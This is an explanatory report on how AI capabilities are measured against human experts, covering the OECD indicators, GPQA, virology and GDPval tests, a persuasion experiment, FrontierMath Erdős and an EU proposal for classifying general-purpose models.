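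Problem solving also had relevant tests, and its authors listed five to ten AI benchmarks for each level, along with human tests that researchers could adapt. For the remaining five scales, the experts had few suitable tests or used none, and relied on different substitutes:

- **Creativity and social interaction:** They compared well-known systems with the level descriptions. The few creativity tests that existed covered only the lower levels.
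- **Knowledge, learning and memory:** They examined how systems were designed and worked out what each design could store, retrieve and learn.
- **Manipulation:** They found 11 benchmark tasks for the lower levels, but nothing that covered level 4 or 5 thoroughly.
- **Robotic intelligence:** They combined published research with workshops and interviews to find a consensus.

Inferring ability from a system's design is the riskiest of these substitutes. It can rule out abilities the system has no mechanism for, such as storing new memories, but it cannot show how well the system performs the tasks its design allows.

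### How far to trust the judgement

The main advantage of expert judgement is its breadth. A panel can consider whether a system adapts to an unfamiliar social situation even if nobody has written a good test for that ability, whereas a scheme based only on existing benchmarks would have to omit it. The scale's descriptions also last longer than tests. When a benchmark becomes saturated, experts can replace it with a harder one and keep the same scale, because the human abilities at the top barely change.

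The judgements are hard to reproduce, however, partly because the OECD gives two different versions of its rating rule. In the overview, a system must have "most aspects" of a level to receive that rating. In the chapter on method, a rating means that AI can reproduce all aspects up to that level, although a particular system may lack some.

The difference matters for language models, which the experts placed on the border between levels 2 and 3 in language. Poor analytical reasoning, invented facts and an inability to learn as they go counted against the models. The experts still gave them level 3 because they had most of the other abilities described at that level. Under a strict "all aspects" rule, they would probably have received level 2. The inability to learn as they go arguably should not have counted, because level 3 requires only that developers can improve a system by fine-tuning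 it.

The OECD also found that its authors disagreed about hallucinations, or invented facts. AI is expected to overcome them at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale. A model that became much more truthful could therefore rise on one scale but not the other. The OECD says later versions may need to make the scales consistent, and accepts that many researchers may disagree with its ratings.

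Expert judgement is also slow. The ratings were seven months old when the OECD published them and are almost two years old in October 2026. They leave out o3 and DeepSeek R1, reasoning models from early 2025 that the OECD postponed to the next edition. The low problem-solving rating for language models looks especially dated. In 2025, language models achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems use the conventional terms of mathematics, as level 2 requires. Results on six contest problems can't prove consistent performance, but they are hard to reconcile with a level 1 rating.

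### What it would take to rate one model

The OECD designed the indicators to describe the field of AI as a whole. Its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* calls them "too broad for evaluating specific AI applications". A regulator could still use the descriptions as a starting point, but would have to turn them into a test.

A regulator would first need to define "consistently". The language scale has six dimensions: the quality of the language, its forms, the number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. Suppose the regulator writes level 3 tasks for each, and a model succeeds on 97%, 96%, 93%, 91%, 84% and 62% of them. If consistent performance means 80% success, the model passes on five dimensions. At 90% it passes on four, and at 95% on only two. The model reaches level 3 under a "most aspects" rule if the standard is 80% or 90%, but not if it is 95%, and it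 fails an "all aspects" rule at all three standards.

The regulator would also have to specify the version of the model and the harness, and write private tasks for levels that have none. Several experts should rate the results separately to show how often they agree. If the rating is meant to place the model between novice and expert, people of known skill would have to do the same tasks, because the level numbers don't provide that comparison.

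Some scales would need to be split. GPT-4o received level 2 for social interaction partly because it has no body, which matters for a care robot but not for a chatbot that persuades people in writing. The reliability rule may also be wrong for some risks, because a criminal may need only one success in twenty attempts, while an employer needs a system that works nearly every time. For these risks, a regulator should report both the highest level the model reaches consistently and how often it succeeds at higher levels.

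The OECD has no rule for combining the nine ratings into one, but it suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This standard includes physical tasks, which Google DeepMind's levels leave out, so no purely digital model could meet it, however expert its work.

### From abilities to occupations

The OECD has since used the indicators for their intended purpose. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares the abilities that occupations require with those of current AI and calculates an "AI Capability Gap" for each occupation. A small gap means that AI's abilities are close to those the occupation requires.

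Under the OECD's earlier plan, job experts judge the level an occupation needs on each scale, and analysts then compare it with AI's level. For example, the OECD tentatively judged that adapting lessons to different pupils, one of a teacher's tasks, requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI's 2024 ratings fall short of these by two, three and two levels respectively.

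The 2026 measure covers about 900 occupations. A trade-press article, Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, gives these overall gaps for groups of those occupations.

| Occupational group | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
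| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Bookkeeping clerks are among the occupations with a gap at or near zero, but a particular model may still be unable to keep a firm's books. If the measure uses the published ratings, it combines the language skills of a chatbot with the problem-solving skills of a planning program, and there may be no single product that has both. The OECD stresses that the gap is not a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and social choices.

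The results are sensitive to the ratings. According to Wealth Professional, if AI's cognitive abilities advanced by one level, high exposure would extend to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. Borderline decisions, such as rating language models at level 3 in language rather than level 2, could therefore affect how exposed whole professions appear.

The OECD had planned to update the ratings in early 2026, start a monthly survey of experts that year and begin developing new tests in 2027. The publication list on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, goes up to the exposure paper of May 2026 and includes no revised ratings.

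## Testing models directly against human experts

The OECD's experts judged AI's abilities without giving people the same tasks. Other researchers give people and models the same work and score both. This defines "expert" by measured performance, which depends on which people take part and what help they have.

### GPQA: specialists, non-specialists and the web

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. It reports that highly skilled people from other fields got only 34%, even with unrestricted web access for over 30 minutes on average.

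Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, the non-specialists knew 12% of the answers and the specialists 53%, so the raw scores understate the gap between the two groups.

Most reported model scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both specialists who checked them answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out. On 1 September 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20%. The gap is half a question, and each score has a margin of error of about three points because the test has so few questions. Vals AI has stopped running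 the test on new models because it is saturated.

The models' lead over specialists is probably smaller than the 30-point gap between their scores of 95% and 65%. The specialists were scored on the full set and the models on Diamond, which leaves out every question that either specialist got wrong. New specialists would probably score above 65% on Diamond. Measuring the lead would require giving the Diamond questions to specialists who had no part in selecting them.

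The model's score also depends on who runs the test. Anthropic reported 65% on Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributed the difference to test settings, which testers often don't disclose. Ten points is about a third of the gap between the scores of GPQA's non-specialists and specialists.

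### Virology: questions matched to each expert

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well people and models solve practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts answer questions matched to their specialties, because a specialist in one branch of a science may know little about another, and a general test can understate their ability.

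According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. After review, editing and trials on non-experts, 322 questions remained, and 221 of them include an image. For the human baseline, virologists declared their areas of expertise and answered only questions tailored to those areas.

*AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that these experts averaged 22.1% with internet access. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 43.8%, and it did better than 94% of the experts when compared with each on that expert's own questions.

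This design is fair to the experts because nobody has to answer questions outside their field. But because the experts answered different questions, their scores cannot be combined into a single ranking that includes o3. The 94% figure is the share of separate comparisons that o3 won. Each comparison used only part of the test, so chance could affect the result more, and the virologists themselves decided what they were expert in.

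The o3 model beat 94% of the experts but got 56% of the questions wrong. Any report of the result should include both numbers, because a regulator who saw only the rank might assume that o3 gave dependable advice, and one who saw only the score might think its advice was poor. Only a test with novices can show whether such advice would help them.

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found a similar lead on part of the same test. The study ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. On the text-only virology questions, the best score rose more than fourfold between models released in November 2022 and those released in April 2025, and o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. These scores aren't comparable with scores on the full test, because most of its questions require interpreting images.

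### GDPval: samples of professional work

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, asked professionals to compare finished pieces of work, because a legal brief or a sales presentation has no settled answer as an exam question does. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Among the occupations in each sector where at least 60% of the work is digital, they chose those with the largest total pay, using GPT-4o to classify the tasks. This gave 44 occupations, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

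Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product a professional made in response, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

The published comparison covers 220 of these tasks. Other professionals in the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told whether a person or a model had produced each one. A comparison took over an hour on average. The models did every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per model on each task.

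Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the best models as approaching experts in quality. The results date from autumn 2025. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the results shouldn't be used to place a current model.

This measure counts a tie as a win for the model, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called one comparison in ten a tie, for example, that model would win 45% and tie 10%, for a score of 55%. A model at 47.6% would then still be some way behind. Reports would be easier to interpret if they gave wins and ties separately, or counted a tie as half a win.

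Graders also disagree, with two human graders reaching the same verdict 71% of the time. If there were no ties and one product in each pair were better, this would mean that each grader picked the better one about 82% of the time. Such errors raise the weaker side's apparent win rate. A model whose work was truly better on 30% of tasks would appear to win 37%, because graders would wrongly prefer its work more often than they wrongly rejected it.

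The researchers also could not fully hide where the work came from. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Such clues might have influenced the judgments of graders who had views about AI.

Presentation also affected the results. Claude did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly but lost mainly because of formatting errors. Without any change to the model itself, a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, including by viewing the finished pages as images, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

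GDPval comes closer to real work than an exam does, but it still leaves out much of a job. The tasks come with full instructions and no chance to ask follow-up questions, whereas professionals often have to find out what the client wants. Models did worse when given less context. The tasks also exclude physical work, conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. A high win rate is therefore evidence that a model can produce documents to specification, which is only part of an accountant's or lawyer's expertise.

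### Persuasion: a live contest

Persuasion has no answer key either, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The preprint, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities, was first released in June 2026 and later revised.

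Members of the public rated how far they agreed with a policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model trying to increase their agreement. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. They rated the position again afterwards. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

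The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The table gives the average shift each group produced compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI models gained.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
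|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Members of the public who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to help the human persuaders perform at their best. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 to everyone except the random group, paid the debaters to prepare and let them choose the topics. As coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views and what the AI would have written instead. They improved by one point, which could be chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

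Limiting the AI's reply length and speed had a much larger effect. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less strongly.

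What counts as "equal conditions" therefore depends on the question. The slowed version is the fairer test of whether a model argues better than an expert, and it shows a tie. But speed is part of what the model can do once someone puts it online, so the unrestricted version is the better test of what happens then, and the model wins. A regulator concerned about mass manipulation should give more weight to the unrestricted result, though the restricted one shows that limiting message length might reduce the risk.

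In a separate experiment, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers in this test came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, their conversations increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while conversations with the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effects did not last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

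The result also covers only typed conversation between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that humans may have an advantage in face-to-face conversation. Debaters and canvassers may well owe some of their skill to voice and presence, which are absent from typed chat.

### The people decide the verdict

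In the persuasion study, the AI's rating depends on which group it is compared with. The slowed AI moved opinions by roughly 10 points, about twice as much as the average member of the public did, but it did no better than the coached debaters. Similarly, a score of 60% on GPQA would be far above the skilled non-specialists' score and slightly below the specialists'.

Professional status is an unreliable guide to which group performs better. Half of the canvassers had held about 10,000 conversations or more, yet as a group they did no better than amateurs who had qualified through a tournament. A regulator that defined experts by job title would have set a slightly lower threshold than one that selected the best performers from the general public.

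*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts human and model results on a common scale for technical and scientific tests. It estimates that the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and specialists in 2025. It forecasts that they will reach the level of top performers in October 2027, with a range from May 2027 to March 2028. A law that applied once AI "matches humans" could therefore have taken effect as early as late 2022 or still not apply, depending on which group of humans was used for comparison.

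These dates are rough because the human data is sparse and researchers collected it in different ways at different levels of difficulty. Its creators also warn that reaching specialist level on a benchmark doesn't mean a model can replace specialists at work.

Comparison groups also differ in the help they have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline is AI-assisted. An expert who uses a chatbot every day is harder to beat than the same expert with only a textbook. The AI-assisted baseline also rises as chatbots improve, so a threshold based on it has to name the tools and the date.

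### What a human baseline has to show

Reporting standards can at least make these choices visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests of their models. For a human baseline, they should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. They should also report the human results, the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer without a baseline should explain why and supply another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

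Developers have been slow to follow the reporting standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from leading developers in spring 2025 against it. All three gave several of the recommended details, but they included many inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them.

A developer could report its baseline accurately and still have a poor one, for example if it tested five volunteers who had no reason to try hard. The sample has to represent the experts the rule refers to, and people who volunteer may be less busy or more confident than other experts. Pay matters too, because a model can easily outperform specialists who are bored. The persuasion study paid bonuses, so it is hard to argue that its debaters lost through lack of effort.

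The remaining problem is uncertainty in the expert average, because specialists are scarce and expensive and baselines are therefore often small. Suppose twelve experts take a test and average 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, meaning a typical score is about 15 points from the average. The standard error of the average is 15 divided by the square root of 12, or 4.3 points. With twelve people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.2 standard errors, or 9.5 points, on either side of the average.

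The experts' true average could plausibly be anywhere from 55.5% to 74.5%. As *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. A score of 70% would therefore not show whether a model was better or worse than the average expert. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many experts.

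| Number of experts | Margin of error on their average | Chance that a model just short of the 90th percentile beats them all |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±9.5 points | 28% |
| 29 | ±5.7 points | 5% |
| 48 | ±4.4 points | 0.6% |
| 100 | ±3.0 points | Under 0.01% |

The last column concerns rank rather than an average, and a dozen experts are even less useful for estimating it. If the model beats nine of the twelve, its true percentile could be anywhere from about the 43rd to the 95th, which runs from below Competent to Expert on Google DeepMind's scale. Even beating all twelve doesn't establish Expert level, because a model just short of that level would beat all twelve 28% of the time. The model would have to beat 29 experts out of 29 to bring that chance below 5%, and 299 out of 299 to show that it had reached the 99th percentile. These figures assume that each contest is decided without error,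 which is optimistic.

A small sample can still reveal a large difference. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), which compared people and language models on a test of reasoning about other minds, calculated that 13 participants per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a large effect. The study then tested 172 people. A regulator could use a dozen experts to show that a model was far behind or far ahead of them, but not to decide a borderline case.

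Grading the same tasks more times is no substitute for adding tasks, because judgements about the same task tend to agree. GDPval has nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 for each model. The margin of error on the 47.6% would be about two percentage points if all those judgements were independent, but nearly seven if the nine judgements on each task always agreed.

### Above the best expert

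All these methods need people who can do some of the tasks better than the model. According to Epoch AI's description of its open-problems benchmark, *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics still challenged AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems meant only for the best human experts. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* lists "expert human superiority" among the features of the older type of test and argues that the combination of features is obsolete.

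Once a model beats the best available expert, recruiting more experts of the same quality adds no information, because the model already ranks first and stays there however much it improves. Harder questions help only until nobody can write and answer them. After that, testers have to use problems that no one has solved.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) took this step in September 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a website that records their status. From the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom selected the 68 he considered the most interesting and apparently difficult. Each problem's solution, if a person produced it, had to merit a paper in a leading journal.

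No answer key exists, so models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. A model may prove or disprove each statement. Each model tries every problem once and can spend at most $300 and 72 hours on it, without internet access or human guidance.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved a third problem during the benchmark run, but the solution cost $405, which was over the limit, so it did not count. Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

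Solving two of these 68 problems gives a score of only 3%, but every mathematician who had worked on them had scored zero. A percentile scale based on those mathematicians would rank a model above all of them whether it solved one problem or all 68, so the scale can't distinguish between those results.

The results also don't show that Astra is a better mathematician than any human. Bloom left out every problem that people had already settled, so human mathematicians would score zero on the set. The four models that scored zero match that result, but this doesn't make them as good as human mathematicians. People also worked under different conditions, with decades to try the problems and no $300 limit.

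Failures are also hard to interpret. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money before expressing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case from an earlier Erdős problem, in which an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Some of the 68 statements might even be impossible to prove or disprove in Lean's system. A regulator using a test that experts have passed at least knows that success is possible.

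Such a test still relies on people to judge what a solution is worth. Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement", and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a topic that both he and Erdős favoured. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort its other set of unsolved problems by significance. The human reference is now an opinion about importance, which has the same reproducibility problems as the OECD's ratings.

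The test will also become less useful as its problems are solved. By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The count combines solutions from the official benchmark runs with others that people or AI systems found outside the benchmark's limits, so it is not any model's score. But a future model might have been trained on these 17 solutions, and a fair comparison would then have to use the remaining 51 problems.

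A legal threshold above human level therefore could not be defined by expert performance. It could instead require a model to solve a stated number of named problems within a stated budget, with software verifying the answers. Regulators could compare models by the number each solved under the same conditions, but they would have no human score on which to base the threshold.

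## The EU proposal for deciding whether a model is general-purpose

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, so regulators must decide which models are general-purpose before asking how expert they are. This means they also need a threshold at the lower end of the scale. In 2025, four researchers proposed to the European Commission's science service that regulators set it by measuring a model's abilities. The Commission has so far preferred a simpler test, based on the amount of computing used to train the model and the kind of output it produces.

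### The definition in the Act

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and that other companies can build into a variety of systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the provider releases the model, but it excludes models still in research, development or prototyping that have not reached the market.

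The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose, give some guidance on which models are general-purpose. Recital 97 bases the definition on what a model can do, particularly its generality and competence. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general and competent if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a large amount of data through self-supervision, such as filling in hidden words. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

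Judging a model by its size can give a different answer from judging it by its ability. A billion-parameter model might be too weak to do much competently, while a smaller one might do many things well. The Act also doesn't specify how competent a model has to be, compared with whom, or how many tasks count as a wide range.

Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source providers can be exempt from the documentation duty. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. Too broad a definition makes small developers do this paperwork for models that can hardly do anything, while under too narrow a definition, companies that build products on a model may not get the information they need about it.

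### Four abilities instead of a list of tasks

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, try to turn the Act's wording into a measurement. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released the study in October 2025 along with five others by outside experts. The study is not the Commission's position, and the editors describe all six studies as their authors' opinions.

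Burden and colleagues wanted a procedure that followed the Act closely, gave a clear answer, was hard to manipulate and would stay useful for about two years. Since nobody can test every task, they test the abilities that tasks have in common. If a model is competent across enough of these abilities, they infer that it can do a wide range of tasks.

They started from a list of 14 abilities, which two of them had helped to adapt from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, also the basis of Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100. They chose four domains from it:

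- **Attention and search:** focusing on the relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria
- **Comprehension and expression:** understanding language or other meaningful material, and producing it
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples and learning from instructions
- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** working with numbers and drawing conclusions from rules

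Burden and colleagues consider these four the minimum for a general-purpose model, but accept that others could defend a different selection. They leave out physical and sensory abilities, which makes sense for a law that covers chatbots. Their reason for also leaving out planning and metacognition is less clear, since many ordinary jobs depend on them.

Under this proposal, a model that cannot take instructions for new tasks, whether as text, speech or examples, is not general-purpose and is not tested. Other models are tested in a medium they can handle, so a speech model would be given spoken questions. A model that handles several media needs to be competent in only one of them. The regulator also has to decide in advance which tools the model may use.

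### Rating what each question demands

The proposal relies on the ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") method, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. All four researchers behind the EU proposal were on that team, so they are recommending their own method.

ADeLe rates every test question on 18 scales, from 0 (the question doesn't need the ability) to 5 or above. In a well-known psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the person taking the test must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this could be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A logic puzzle about which As are Bs and which Cs are Ds could be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding minds.

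The scales cover general abilities, five areas of knowledge, and two things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. The first is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The second is volume. Ten simple additions take longer than one and allow more mistakes, but they require no more mathematics. A measure outside the 18 scales covers how hard the answer is to guess.

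Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate them all, using written descriptions and examples of each level. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on joint ratings. Average agreement was 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the joint ratings, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

GPT-4o therefore seems to apply the descriptions much as people do. But this exercise compared opinions about difficulty, so it doesn't show how many people could answer a level 4 question. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, and it might underrate the difficulty of questions it can answer easily. The human check makes a large bias of this kind less likely.

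Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to ability. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the research as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). It reports that one small model scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. A regulator could therefore judge the same model excellent or hopeless at reasoning, depending on which benchmark it used.

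The demand ratings explain much of the difference. The benchmark with the highest score mostly contains easy questions, and the one with the lowest requires reasoning at levels 4 and 5. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, which requires less reasoning but much more scientific knowledge than the benchmark where it scored 61.8%. None of the 20 benchmarks in the collection measured the abilities its creators claimed without also depending heavily on others.

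### Reading an ability off the curve

To measure a model's logical reasoning, the tester first removes every question that has a higher level on any other scale than on reasoning. The tester then groups the remaining questions by reasoning level and works out the share the model gets right in each group. Suppose a physics question needs level 2 reasoning and level 5 knowledge of natural science. A model that fails it probably lacks the knowledge, so including the question would make the model's reasoning look worse than it is. The question still counts towards the curve for scientific knowledge.

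This filter left Zhou and colleagues with 3,785 of the 16,108 questions for measuring the natural science knowledge of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. None of those questions were at level 0 or 1, because any question that requires so little science requires more of something else. The filter is also incomplete, since it keeps questions that are equally demanding on several scales. If a level 4 science question also requires level 4 reasoning, a model may fail it because of the reasoning, which would lower the model's science score.

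The tester then fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates. If *a* is the model's ability level and *k* is how steeply the curve falls, the chance of success at demand level *d* is

1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*))).

A model's ability level *a* is defined as the difficulty *d* at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate it as the area under the curve, which for capable models is usually almost the same as the 50% point. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability level of 4.3 in natural science. If *k* were 1, it would get about 91% of level 2 questions right, 79% at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

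A model's ability level depends much less on the mix of questions than its average score does. Llama got 62% of the 3,785 science questions right. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability level of 4.3. Unlike a ranking, the ability level also doesn't depend on which other models take the test.

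The method is less reliable above level 5, where there are very few good questions and the curve is therefore an extrapolation. To control the curve's shape, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial data point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail every question, and give it half of the total weight in the calculation. An ability level above 5 depends partly on that choice.

The EU proposal also needs evidence that abilities measured on these questions carry over to other tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's demand levels whether a given model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The program averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks.

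Only five of the 15 models reached 0.85 on familiar tasks, and only GPT-4o did on new ones, so Burden and colleagues are too generous in describing the method as routinely reaching 0.85 or higher. The predictions are good evidence that demand levels are useful, but weaker evidence that the four domains in the EU proposal are enough, because they also used all 18 scales and the guessing measure.

### A human scale that nobody has built

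An ability level of 4 doesn't show whether a model is competent by human standards. Burden and colleagues therefore propose to calibrate, or "norm", the levels against people, so that one person in 10^*l* would succeed at level *l*. Nobody has carried out this calibration, and all the model scores in the study use the original scale.

This is difficult because it would take many people. The last column below shows how many would have to try a question for a 95% chance of at least one success.

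| Level | Share of people who would succeed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

Burden and colleagues say level 5 would require about 100,000 people, the number that would produce one success on average. Even then, there would be a 37% chance that nobody succeeded. They consider a study of that size clearly infeasible.

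For the lower levels, the proposal is to recruit people online to answer a few hundred questions per domain, with dozens of answers to each question. That would work at level 1. At level 2, if 50 people tried a question, there would be a 61% chance that none of them got it right, so testers would have to pool results from many questions.

For the upper levels, the proposal suggests fitting a curve to the human results at moderate difficulty and extending it upwards. Small errors in those results would then have large effects on the predictions. If 10% of people succeed at level 1 and 1% at level 2, an S-shaped curve predicts that about one person in 130,000 would succeed at level 5. If 2% succeed at level 2 instead, the prediction becomes about one in 8,000, roughly sixteen times as high.

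They also suggest using language models to pick out the hardest questions and giving a few of these to human experts. This would confirm that somebody can answer them, but would not show how rare such people are. On multiple-choice questions such as GPQA's, lucky guesses would also make the answers seem more widely known than they are, so the testers would have to use open questions or correct for guessing.

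As with Google DeepMind's levels, the results would depend on the reference population. Burden and colleagues recommend screening participants by education or technical experience, or dividing them into groups, but they don't say which population the Act's word "competently" refers to.

The new scale would also change what a cut-off means. On the existing scale, Burden and colleagues describe 3.0 as intermediate and 4.5 as well above average. On the human scale, one person in 1,000 could do a task at 3.0, and about one in 32,000 could do a task at 4.5. The label "competent" would probably understate either level. A regulator that adopted a cut-off of 4.0 before the calibration would have to choose the cut-off again afterward.

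### Which models would qualify

Burden and colleagues leave the choice of cut-off to the authorities, but they show how different cut-offs would affect 15 models. The table lists five of these models. The 14-billion-parameter model is "distilled", meaning its developers trained it on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
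|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | No | No | No |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three means differ in how much a low score in one domain reduces the result. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the four domain scores and takes the fourth root, and the harmonic mean divides four by the sum of their reciprocals. A model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would have an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5.

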